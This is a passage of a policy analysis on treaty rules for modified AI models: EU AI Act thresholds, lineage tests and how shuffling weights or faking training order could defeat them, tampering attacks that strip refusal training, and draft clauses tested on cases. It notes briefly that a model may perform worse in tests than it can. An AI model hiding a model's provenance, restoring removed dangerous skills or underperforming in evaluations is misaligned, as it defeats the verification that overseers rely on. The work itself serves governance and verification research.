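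| SB 53 | As covered if all training together exceeds 10²⁶ operations | When the total crosses the threshold, or the developer deploys a substantially modified version | The developer |
| Draft agreement of 2025 | By limiting the further training | More than 10²³ FLOP of post-training | The state that allowed it |

### Can a model leave by becoming less capable?

None of these laws or drafts contains a conversion procedure like New START's. The American rules count past training, which no later change can reduce. The draft agreement restricts the act of training, so weakening a model afterwards does not affect whether the training was lawful.

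The AI Act provides ways for a model to lose its systemic-risk status. When a provider notifies the Commission that a model has crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, it can argue that the model still lacks "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must supply evidence, such as test results, the model's size and how it was trained. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the stricter category and its provider keeps only the ordinary duties.

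Parts of this procedure would suit a treaty. The owner bears the burden of proof, as it did for large aircraft under START I. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, much as an aircraft with doubtful wiring still counted under the CFE Treaty. The procedure also has, in effect, a rule against re-conversion, since a provider that wins must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

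But the procedure was designed for models that were never very capable, and it fits converted ones badly. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so notice is often due before training is complete. The Commission says it may consider later information. The evidence it suggests does not include an attempt to restore a lost skill, so the Commission could accept a model that a day of fine-tuning would make dangerous again.

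When the Commission has placed a model in the stricter category by an individual decision, the provider can also ask for a reassessment after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A successful modification might qualify. This is probably the closest thing to conversion in any of these instruments, though the Commission has not described what kind of modification would be enough.

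The Commission has been clearer about what would not end a model's systemic-risk status than about what would. Safety measures do not end it, because they reduce a danger that the Commission considers still present. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would presumably count as a safety measure. Unlearning is harder to classify, since a developer could describe it as either a safety measure or a loss of capability.

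Even perfectly removing one skill might not take a model out of the European category, because the test is whether its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A model that had lost all knowledge of viruses but remained among the best at programming and mathematics would still meet that test. New START, by contrast, classified a bomber by whether it could carry nuclear weapons, regardless of how advanced it was otherwise. A developer would probably have to make the whole model worse to remove it from the category, for example by very deep pruning.

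Another obstacle is the rule that one provider's versions of a model all count as the same model. If a developer uses unlearning to remove a skill from one version but still offers the original, the two count as a single model that has the skill.

A model can also leave the regulated category without being changed. The Commission does not tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level and expects the standard to rise as models improve. A model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may no longer be so in 2028, and its provider could then have an argument for relief. A moving standard makes sense for supervising the leading companies, but it suits arms control less well, because a model that can help somebody make a virus more transmissible keeps that ability when a better model appears.

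### Small changes with large effects

The most serious criticism of compute fractions is that a modification using little compute can matter more than one using a lot. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, give the example of a developer that trains its model not to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons. Somebody else may be able to override that training. They add that a modifier can accidentally make a model more dangerous, since a legitimate improvement may also help people do harm.

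The experiments in the previous section support the criticism. Restoring removed knowledge took far less than a third of the original computation, while removing it durably by distillation took far more. If the Commission treated distillation as a modification, an outside company that used it to remove a dangerous skill could become a provider, while a company that restored the skill would not.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the legal test is whether a modification has changed the model significantly. The fraction of the original compute used for the modification is only an indicator, and officials still have to assess each case. They could therefore treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it used little compute. But the Commission's *General FAQ* tells companies that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", namely when they use more than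 a third of the original compute. A company that relied on this assurance would have good reason to object if the Commission later applied the broader test.

The original provider of a model with systemic risk already has to assess and reduce the model's dangers throughout its life, and the Commission's reasoning implies that this includes the foreseeable effects of smaller modifications. Williams and colleagues doubt that this duty can go far enough, because original developers are unlikely to predict every modification. Modifiers may also know too little about the underlying model to judge the risks of their changes.

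Williams and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting with the original developers. They fear that regulating a large and varied group of modifiers directly would be hard and would discourage useful work. They think governments should add targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This approach is reasonable when a developer keeps the model on its own computers, because it can restrict what customers do to the model, but it can restrict very little once the weights are public.

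### Repeated changes and unverifiable numbers

A fractional threshold also encourages people to divide a large modification into smaller ones. If three companies in turn train a model further, each using 30 per cent of the original computation, they add 90 per cent in total, but none crosses the European threshold. The Commission has set no rule for adding up changes by different companies. Measuring all later training against the first base model, as a fixed baseline like START I's, would close this gap.

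This would require a record of each model's history, and even one company's figures are uncertain. The Commission lets providers estimate compute by any method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. If a modifier reports that it used 30 per cent of the original compute, and the estimates for the modification and the original model are each off by the full 30 per cent in opposite directions, the true share could be as low as 16 per cent or as high as 56 per cent.

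Companies also have to decide which operations to count. For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts the computation used to generate private training examples, even those the developer discards. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count computation spent on training a separate model to score the answers, or computation that went into the teacher model in distillation. A developer might therefore choose a method partly because less of its computation counts.

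The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one at present, and it is looking for other measures that small companies could apply easily. Large amounts of computation also leave traces. The guidelines include a formula that multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed used. By this formula, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at half their top speed would need about seven weeks to reach the one-third threshold for the 70-billion-weight model. A single H100 could fine-tune the same model on a billion tokens in about ten days, if it had enough memory, and an outsider would be unlikely to notice.

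The Commission can demand a company's records and fine it for withholding them. It acknowledges that it may need non-public details of the training process to tell whether a release is a new model or a version of an old one. A foreign government would have no right to see those details unless a treaty granted one.

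## What could another state confirm about a modified model?

Under New START, a converted bomber stopped being counted only if the other side could confirm that this particular aircraft could no longer employ nuclear weapons. If a treaty gave foreign inspectors the right to examine a modified AI model, they would also have to establish which model it came from and whether the unmodified original still exists.

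### Where did the model come from?

Public records are a poor guide to a model's parentage. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models, have no documented parentage, and that nobody verifies the entries that do exist.

A *lineage test* is a statistical test of whether one model derives from another. It works because training starts from random weights, and traces of them survive in the finished model. Developers who work separately start from different random weights, so their models carry different traces. A modified model inherits the traces of the original.

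*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models are related. The *null hypothesis*, the assumption the test tries to disprove, is that the two models started from independent random weights. The test measures how similar the models are and calculates a *p-value*, the probability of finding at least that much similarity if the null hypothesis were true. A tiny p-value means that the models are almost certainly related.

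One of their measures uses the order of the units in a layer, which is arbitrary. An engineer could move the fifth unit to the nine-hundredth place, along with its connections, and the network would still compute the same thing. The units in models that two developers trained separately therefore have no reason to line up. Fine-tuning a model changes its units but keeps their order.

The test pairs the units of the two models so that the pairs are as similar as possible, then compares their positions. For h units, the rank correlation is

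ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (h(h² − 1)),

where d is the difference in position within each pair. Suppose a layer has four units. The first unit of each model pairs with the second unit of the other, and the remaining two pair with their exact counterparts. Then Σd² is 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Four units prove little, since even a perfect match would occur by chance once in 24 times. With ten units the chance is one in 3.6 million. Each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 11,008 such units, and the test combines the results from all of them.

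Zhu and colleagues used this design to compare 21 models, 210 pairs in all, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had 750 billion more tokens of training than Llama 2, or 37.5 per cent of the original amount. That is more than the third at which the European Commission would normally treat a modifier's work as a new model, although the further training took place in two stages. A model can therefore be legally new and still be easy to trace. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not link them.

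Somebody who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one. Each unit in these layers has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both sets together or the network stops working properly. The second test matches units between the two models, first using one set of weights and then the other, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It does not give exact p-values, but its results on the 141 pairs of unrelated models looked like those of a test that does. It still linked a modified model to its base after the researchers replaced any one of these layers with a new one trained from scratch.

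The second test also works on pruned models. Meta said it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning the larger Llama 3.1-8B. The test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers supplied the smaller model's 28. It also indicated which 8,192 of the 14,336 units in a layer Meta had probably kept.

Later work has found similar traces after other changes. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, calculate a score that is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In small language models, the score was still 0.999 after quantisation to 8 or 6 bits, and at least 0.855 after 70 per cent of the weights were pruned. Among public models, CodeLlama scored only 0.336 against Llama 2 because it had been trained much further, but no unrelated model scored above 0.0004.

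Their score needs a set of unrelated models of the same design, to show how much similarity occurs by chance. The Llama 2 comparison used seven, so its p-value could not fall below one in eight, however high the score. For a secret model with a unique design, there might be no such models. The first test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem because the examiner can create as many comparisons as needed by shuffling the units of one model.

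### Tests without the weights

A government that will not hand over a model's weights might still let inspectors query the model. But comparing its answers with another model's can mislead inspectors about whether the two are related. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of Llama 2, its base model, than some unrelated models' predictions did.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) deal with this by adding control models known to be unrelated. They give every model the same random prompts and record the first token of each reply. The suspected base model's tokens must match the modified model's significantly more often than any control's do.

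Suppose a modified model gives the same token as its suspected base on 50 per cent of prompts and as the closest control on 45 per cent. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine with 300 prompts, but about one time in 20,000 with 3,000 prompts.

On more than 600 public models with up to four billion weights, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true relationships, and 90 to 95 per cent of its positive findings were correct. When the examiners checked for one particular base model, as a government with a specific suspicion would, nearly all the positive findings were correct. Using more prompts uncovered more true relationships but also produced more false positives, because the test began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls, chosen at random from a varied collection, fewer than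 10 per cent of the positive findings were correct. The test could justify a request for an inspection, but an accusation of cheating would need better evidence.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different trace. A language model memorises text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled the training documents at random, an unrelated model should do no better on the later ones except by chance. In tests on over 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

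The method also strongly suggested that one widely used research model was mislabeled. Its public description states that the developers trained it on a version of their dataset without duplicates, but they appear to have used the version with duplicates. A treaty body might catch a false declaration about training data in the same way.

However, the calculation assumes that the documents were in random order. A hostile government could sort its documents by how well a rival's model predicts them, then present the result as the training order of its own model. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require developers to deposit a record of the order before training began.

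| Test | What examiners need | What weakens or defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, order of units | Both sets of weights, from models of one design | Shuffling the units after fine-tuning |
| Zhu and colleagues, two pairings | Both sets of weights; designs may differ | Unknown disguises; the error rate is not exact |
| Thakur and Khoury | Both sets of weights, with the same number and width of layers; unrelated models for comparison | Very heavy pruning or long further training; removing whole layers rules the test out |
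| Nikolić and colleagues | Replies to about 3,000 prompts; control models | Heavy modification, deliberate disguise, badly chosen controls |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Replies, and part of the base model's training order | Fine-tuning that badly damages the model; a false training order |

There is some evidence that disguising a model harms its performance. When Thakur and Khoury tried to suppress the traces in a small network, lowering the score to the threshold reduced performance by 1.5 per cent, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12 per cent. *SELF* (2025) also reports that attacks on its lineage test substantially damaged the model but changed the test result little. But a government with good engineers could try many more methods than these researchers did.

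### What "related" leaves open

Weight-based tests show that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. A developer could therefore save a weak version halfway through training and later present it as the converted form of the finished model. The weak version would pass the lineage test because the two models are related, even though the developer had removed nothing from it.

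Finer tests may help another state trace a modified model's origin. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish among models that share a base, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to list a model's possible ancestors at a stated level of confidence. With either method, the state would still need a record of the covered model from before the modification.

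These weight tests cannot trace a model that has been distilled into a new network. The new network starts from random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent, and Thakur and Khoury's distilled models scored about 0.002. The earlier recovery experiments showed that distillation is also one of the most durable ways to remove a skill. Distillation would destroy the evidence in the weights of where the model came from, whether a developer used it honestly or to copy a covered model's skills into an unregistered one. A treaty that covered distilled models would have to rely on training records.

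### What can it no longer do?

A model that breaks into a test computer has the skill to do so, but one that fails may have failed for reasons other than a lack of skill.

The simplest reason a test can miss a capability is chance. A model that succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After 100 failures, p could still be 3 per cent, because a model with that success rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker who can let such a model try a thousand times would expect about 30 successes. This calculation covers only the prompts and tools that the examiners used, and somebody else may find better ones. A model may also perform worse in a test than it is able to.

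*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues that ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and recommends that evaluators also alter the weights or the signals inside the network. The results support doing so even when the only concern is clever prompts. Some of the alterations succeeded more often on models that were also vulnerable to prompts the evaluators had held back, so further training can reveal a weakness before anyone has found the prompt that exploits it.

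*TamperBench* (2026) applied a standard set of such attacks to 21 open-weight models. All of them could be made to give highly harmful answers while remaining useful for other work. The models had learned to refuse dangerous requests but, for the most part, presumably still had the knowledge needed to answer them. Training a model to refuse is therefore a very weak form of conversion, however well the model scores before tampering. *TamperBench* did not cover methods that try to leave a model without dangerous knowledge, and the experiments on unlearning and filtering are better evidence about those.

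OpenAI has used further training to help decide whether to publish a model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), its researchers tried to make gpt-oss, an open-weight model, as dangerous as they could before its release. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on contests that involve breaking into a prepared system. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology.

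This is probably the best available pattern for a treaty test. If the treaty set the examiners' budget and the passing score in advance, it would not have to define when a skill is "gone". OpenAI was judging its own model, though, and under a treaty someone else would have to do the training.

A passing result would also become less reliable over time, because newer training methods could restore the removed skill. Examiners can retest a published model, as inspectors could recheck a disarmed trainer aircraft under the CFE Treaty, but if a new method restores the skill, nobody can recall the copies. A treaty should therefore require a model to pass by a wider margin if its owner intends to publish it than if it will stay on the owner's computers.

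### Is the original gone?

Engineers normally convert a copy of a model, so the original survives, and further copies are easy to make. The 70-billion-weight model from the first section takes up 140 gigabytes, which an ordinary gigabit connection can transfer in about 19 minutes. At 4 bits per weight, the transfer takes less than five minutes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines its methods one by one as possible models for AI. One method is bookkeeping, which works for uranium because removing a kilogram from a container leaves the container a kilogram lighter. But copying an AI model leaves the original file unchanged, so there is no shortfall for an inspector to find.

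Several tools could help, each with a different gap.

A *hash* is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. A developer could give other governments the hash of a covered model without revealing any of its weights. Inspectors who later calculated the same hash from a file would know that it was the declared model. But as Thakur and Khoury note, a hash no longer matches after any change to the weights. A quantised copy would have a different hash and might be just as dangerous. Unlike missiles, which each have their own serial number, identical copies of a file have the same hash, so it cannot help anybody count them.

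Inspectors could watch a developer erase a model or shred the drives that hold it, as START I inspectors watched the destruction of mobile missiles. If they check the file's hash first, they know that the right model was on those drives, but not whether other drives hold copies.

*Secure hardware* could do more if it were in place early enough. If a developer encrypts a model's weights as soon as training produces them, and the key exists only inside chips that never release it, destroying the chips makes every encrypted copy useless. The other government would still have to believe that nobody had copied the weights before encryption or while the chips were using them, and that the chips had no hidden flaw. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) mentions a related idea of advanced hardware that alerts an international authority when it detects unauthorised code or network traffic. Chips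 already in use without such features would not send the alert.

Monitoring computing sites is better at detecting the use of a model than its possession. A large data centre needs a lot of power and cooling, which outsiders can observe, and inspectors inside it could check what the machines are doing. A stored file gives off no comparable signal. Even running the 4-bit version of the 70-billion-weight model takes only about 35 gigabytes of memory, plus some working space, so one modern AI chip is enough. Monitoring could therefore limit how many copies of a forbidden model a state runs at once, which would help if the danger came from thousands of copies attacking computers together, but it would do little about one copy that answers questions on virology.

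Text generated by a hidden copy of the original model might reveal that the copy exists. Kuditipudi and colleagues could link a text of a few hundred tokens to a particular training run, but they had to repeat the last part of that run with the documents in a different order. The permitted, modified version comes from the same run, and its text could also match that run, so a match would not show that anybody had kept the original.

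No combination of these tools can establish that a determined government has kept no copy. At most, they could show that a model never left a set of monitored machines, and only if monitoring began before training. New START likewise tracked each missile from the time it left the factory.

A treaty could avoid depending on deletion of the original model by treating the modified version as a separate item. The original would remain subject to all the treaty's obligations, and only the modified version would move to a category with fewer restrictions. The dangerous model would still exist, but inspectors would no longer have to prove that a file had been deleted.

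### Looking without taking

An inspector with full access to a model's weights could take a copy of the model home, which is impossible with a bomber. If the model is the unmodified original, the inspection would have spread the dangerous capability to another state. If it is the modified version, the inspecting state may be able to restore the skill cheaply, and it would also have acquired a product that cost its owner a great deal to build.

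*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) addresses this conflict as part of a wider study of possible agreements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where the study originated, describes an ideal scheme as one that shows each side that the other is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. The CFE Treaty similarly allowed inspections of look-alikes but let the crew cover sensitive equipment.

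The examiners would have secrets too, including the test questions. A realistic attempt to restore a model's knowledge of biological weapons would require material that no government should give to another.

Most of the treaty measures have some counterpart for models, but the counterparts need different degrees of access.

| Treaty measure | Nearest counterpart for a model | Access to secret weights | What stays uncertain |
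|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition of the first converted item | Demonstration of the removal method on a less valuable model | None to the valuable model | Whether the method works as well on the valuable one |
| Serial number | Hash | None | How many copies exist |
| Inspection of a converted item | Tests and further training on the owner's computers | Indirect; examiners see results | Whether the computers are running the declared model |
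| Witnessed destruction | Erasing or shredding drives | None, if the owner's computer calculates the hash honestly | Copies elsewhere |
| Leaving pieces in view of satellites | Observation of large computing sites | None | What the computers are doing, and what is in storage |

Exhibitions carry over fairly well to AI models. A developer could apply its removal method to an old model it no longer minds revealing, hand over the weights, and let foreign experts attack them for months. But models vary more than bombers of one type do, and Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that a method that withstood attacks on a small, old model might fail on a large, new one.

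Satellite viewing carries over worst. A severed wing is evidence in itself, whereas a deleted file leaves nothing to display.

Lineage tests may need access to only a small part of a model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, or about 0.7 to 2 per cent, which is far too little to run it. But the tool reads the same positions every time, so a cheat could prepare for it. To make this harder, a treaty could require the owner to divide the file into many pieces and hand over a hash of each. The inspectors would then choose a few pieces at random, and the owner would reveal only those. The inspectors could use the hashes to check that the owner had not altered the pieces after learning which ones they had chosen.

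Capability tests need the whole model. One solution is to run them on a sealed computer that both governments have examined. The owner loads the weights, the inspectors load their tests and training material, and the machine releases only a score. Each side would have to trust that the other had not hidden a way to steal the contents or falsify the result, which is difficult when one of them, or an ally, probably made the chips.

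Opinions differ on how close such methods are to being ready. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Baker (2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but concludes that the research problems he lists need significant progress before states can verify compliance confidently.

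Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible. They suggest that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. This works for monitoring large training runs, which need a building full of chips. It helps less with modified models, because a state can restore a skill using a few chips in a building that inspectors have no reason to visit.

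## What would conversion and attribution rules decide in particular cases?

A treaty needs a rule for deciding a modified model's status from whatever evidence other states can confirm. There seems to be no published proposal for how a single model could stop being covered by an AI treaty, though a thorough search might find one. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that most treaty proposals regulate AI above a threshold of training compute. The November 2025 draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) regulates training runs and research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states could relax or end a whole agreement. Baker touches on how one model descends from another when he notes that breaking a promise to stop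 developing a risky model would produce a new model with a suspect training history.

### Four draft clauses

The clauses below are illustrations for comparing approaches and do not come from any treaty or published proposal. They assume a treaty that covers any model whose original training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

- *Descent.* The treaty covers every model that anyone has made by changing the weights of a covered model, however small the change and however many versions lie in between.
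- *Compute fraction.* A modified model has the same status as its base model, unless the modification used more than a third of the base model's training compute. It is then a new model, and the treaty covers it if the original training and the modification together took more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
- *Tested capability.* The treaty covers a modified model if it reaches the agreed score in a test of any listed skill, whatever the status of its base model.
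- *Agreed procedure.* A model made from a covered model stays covered until its owner has carried out a listed procedure and the other parties have confirmed two things: that the model lacks the skill, and that examiners with an agreed budget could not restore it. It then moves to a category of models that states only have to report.

The descent clause borrows from the CFE Treaty's rule on versions and from California's vetoed SB 1047, the fraction clause from the European guidelines, and the procedure clause from New START.

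Rounding a model's weights to four bits takes almost no computation, so without its opening words, the fraction clause would exempt a four-bit copy of even the most dangerous model.

### Five cases

The base model in the first four cases took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 80 times as much as the 70-billion-weight model used as an example so far. The base model has both listed skills, which are helping to make biological weapons and breaking into computer systems.

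| Case | Descent | Compute fraction | Tested capability | Agreed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tuned with 1% more compute | Covered | Covered | Covered if it shows a listed skill | Covered |
| 2. Pruned to half its size, retrained with 4% | Covered | Covered | Covered if it shows a listed skill | Covered |
| 3. Four-bit copy | Covered | Covered | Covered if it shows a listed skill | Covered |
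| 4. Copy with dangerous biology removed | Covered | Covered | Covered if the biology survives or it can still break into computers | Covered until confirmed, then reported only |
| 5. Uncovered model of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, given 2.5 × 10²⁵ more | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it shows a listed skill | Not covered |

The tested-capability column has to stay conditional, since the result depends on the particular model and on the examiners.

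The descent and fraction clauses give the same result in all five cases. They would give different results if the fifth model had received 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training instead. That is 37.5 per cent of its original training, so it would count as a new model, and the fraction clause would cover it because its total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The descent clause would still not cover it, because it has no covered ancestor. For a model that starts out covered, the two clauses always give the same result, since further training only adds to the total.

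**Case 1.** One per cent here is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost four-fifths of the compute used to train the 70-billion-weight model from scratch. That much training on, say, legal documents might leave the model worse at breaking into computers, although nobody set out to weaken it. The test clause would release it if its score fell far enough. The other three clauses would not, because nobody has tried to remove anything. The disagreement is over whether a skill that has faded through neglect should count as gone. START I did not treat a bomber's neglected capability as gone, as the B-1B showed. That seems right for models too, since a neglected skill is probably even easier to bring back than one that somebody tried to erase.

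**Case 2.** A network half the size needs half as much computation per token, so 4 per cent of the original compute is enough to train it on about 8 per cent of the original text. The experiments on pruning suggest that this could repair much of the damage. Under the test clause, the result would depend on which half the engineer removed. A model pruned to preserve programming ability could lose its biology skill but keep its hacking skill, and one listed skill is enough to keep it covered.

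Pruning also loosens the fraction clause. The half-size model could train on two-thirds as much text as the original before reaching one-third of the original compute, twice as much as a full-size copy could. A drafter could close this gap by counting tokens as well as FLOP.

**Case 3.** Under the descent, fraction and procedure rules, the four-bit copy counts as the model it came from. It usually would under the test clause too, because quantisation tends to weaken a model only slightly. But if the treaty covered models that scored 60 or more, and the original scored 61, the copy might score 59 and be exempt, even though its owner still had the original. Some unlearned models regained most of the removed knowledge after four-bit quantisation, so the test clause could exempt the model in Case 4 but cover a four-bit copy of it. A test clause would have to specify the precisions at which examiners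 run the tests.

**Case 4.** This is the only case in which somebody has tried to convert a model, and the clauses differ most over it. Under the descent clause, the attempt makes no difference. Under the fraction clause, it can only raise the model's compute total, and the most careful removal would produce the model with the highest total. If the developer used the durable method, which takes 60 per cent of the compute needed for retraining, the total would rise from 5 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

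The test and procedure clauses could exempt different models. If the examiners only ask questions, a model that had been unlearned with little compute could pass, just as a tube without its gas generator was "incapable" of launching a missile. The procedure clause also requires the examiners to try to restore what was removed. If they could use 1 per cent of the base model's training compute, they would have 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to run 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at half their top speed for nearly four months. Very little unlearning would withstand that much retraining. In the experiments that trained models to predict medical papers, even a model that had hardly seen medicine in training caught up with far less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the training compute.

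The procedure clause's effect depends on the budget. If the budget is high enough, no model ever leaves the controlled category, the same result as under the descent clause, while a budget near zero makes the clause little more than a test with added paperwork. The parties would have to negotiate that number as hard as the START negotiators bargained over warheads per missile.

The clauses also treat the model's other skill differently. The procedure clause, as drafted, refers only to "the skill", so a model that had lost its biology skill could move to the lighter category even if it could still break into computers. The test clause would keep it out of the lighter category while it had either skill. A treaty that lists several skills should probably release a model only from the duties attached to the skill it has lost.

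**Case 5.** The original and extra training together come to 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a model trained from scratch with that much would be covered. Three of the four clauses don't cover this model, because it has no covered ancestor, its extra training is 31 per cent of the original, and the procedure clause deals only with exit. A cumulative limit like that in California's SB 53 would cover it.

The gap in the fraction clause is limited. A single modification below one-third can carry a model past 10²⁶ only if the model started above 7.5 × 10²⁵, and the total can then reach at most about 1.33 × 10²⁶. If the clause instead measured each change against the version just before it, a series of small changes could raise the total indefinitely. The simplest fix is to use the cumulative total to decide when a model becomes covered, and the other clauses to decide what happens later.

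None of the four clauses covers everything that can raise a model's abilities. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* lists model reuse, such as distillation, and using more computation than usual when a model answers. A distilled model has new weights, so it falls outside the descent clause unless the drafters add it by name. Letting a model compute for longer doesn't change its weights, so only tests under the test clause could detect the difference, and only if the examiners let the model run as long as a determined user would.

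### The same cases under a limit on training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who favour halting the development of superintelligence, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book's website has a draft treaty with the same limits as the November agreement. Article IV of the draft bans any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP, and Article II counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training.

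If the base models are that old, the ban gives quite different results. The fine-tuning in Case 1 is 50 times over the limit, the retraining in Case 2 200 times and the extra training in Case 5 250 times, so all three are violations whatever the models can do afterwards. Case 3 is allowed because rounding weights to four bits is not training under the draft's definition. In Case 4, unlearning that takes little compute would be legal, but durable unlearning would need a special exemption, which the treaty's agency can grant if two-thirds of its Executive Council agree.

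The limit on training is less useful against someone who wants to restore a model's biology knowledge, so it cannot replace a rule on which models may circulate. For the largest model in the medical experiments, undoing the unlearning took about 0.0007 per cent of the original compute. If the same share held for a model of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which nobody has tested, restoration would take 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The draft lets anyone train with less than 10²² FLOP without oversight, and Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s at half speed would finish the restoration in about five days, assuming the model fitted in their memory.

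### Leaving the treaty, or changing category

If the parties accept the removal in Case 4, it is safer to put the model in a reported category like that of the look-alikes, with a duty to announce any further training, than to release it fully. Full release suits a bomber without a wing, but somebody may later find a better method of recovering the model's lost skill.

The CFE Treaty had another category, stored equipment, that might suit the unmodified original. Of the 20,000 tanks each alliance could hold, at least 3,500 had to stay in designated storage sites, each with a continuous fence and no more than three gates. These tanks still counted towards the overall ceiling. Apart from a small allowance for maintenance, an alliance could have up to 550 of them out of storage at any one time. The owner had to give 42 days' notice before removing them and normally had to return them within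 another 42 days.

New START applied the same idea on a smaller scale. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, American bombers in long-term storage in Arizona still counted as deployed until the Air Force converted or eliminated them. Russian inspectors could put tamper-proof seals on the bombers' weapons bays and then only had to check the seals on later visits. A developer could similarly keep the base model encrypted at a monitored site, where the rules would still fully cover it but inspectors would rarely need to disturb it, though this would not address hidden copies.

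### Who may add a procedure?

A closed list for AI models, like the CFE Treaty's list of trainer aircraft, would be out of date before a treaty covering them entered into force, so some way of adding procedures seems unavoidable.

Scher and colleagues would let medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, because a new method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Better unlearning is a new training method, so a treaty that froze training methods would also prevent improvements in converting models, unless it made an exception for research on removal.

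An open list needs somebody to approve additions. New START left that largely to the owner, and the CFE Treaty gave every party a veto. *Article IV* of the book's draft has a more interesting mechanism for training runs, which could also apply to procedures. If the agency does not respond to a report within 30 days, the run is approved. One careful official can still delay approval, because the agency can extend the period as often as it likes, although a state can appeal against excessive delay.

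A two-thirds majority vote would be another compromise between unilateral choice and a veto. Among the CFE Treaty's 29 parties, it would have taken ten states to block a procedure instead of one. This advantage would disappear in the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues want, because the United States and China would be its only initial members and either could block a vote alone. A technical panel with members from other countries would be harder for either government to block, but it would probably also be harder to persuade them to accept it.

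### While the parties disagree

New START let the owner stop counting a disputed bomber, while the CFE Treaty kept a disputed trainer in the count. For models, the choice between these rules depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. A developer loses some business if a harmless model stays covered for an extra year, but ending coverage of a dangerous one may be irreversible, because the developer can publish the weights the next day and a later ruling can't recall them.

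The disputed model should therefore stay covered while the governments try to settle the matter. If they have not done so by a deadline of, say, 90 days, the technical panel would decide. The objecting state could also be required to say what evidence would satisfy it, which would have made the argument over the Trident tubes much more productive.

### Caps on attempts

New START limited each side to ten test bombers because inspectors had no right to examine them. A similar cap on converted copies of a model would be pointless, since anyone who has the file can make more.

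A cap on attempts makes more sense. Suppose the examiners wrongly pass an inadequately converted model 5 per cent of the time. If the results are independent, a developer who submits 20 slightly different versions has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. With three attempts, the chance is 14 per cent. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any condition that would relax an agreement, regardless of the condition's purpose. They would surely do the same with a condition for releasing one model.

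### When somebody restores the skill

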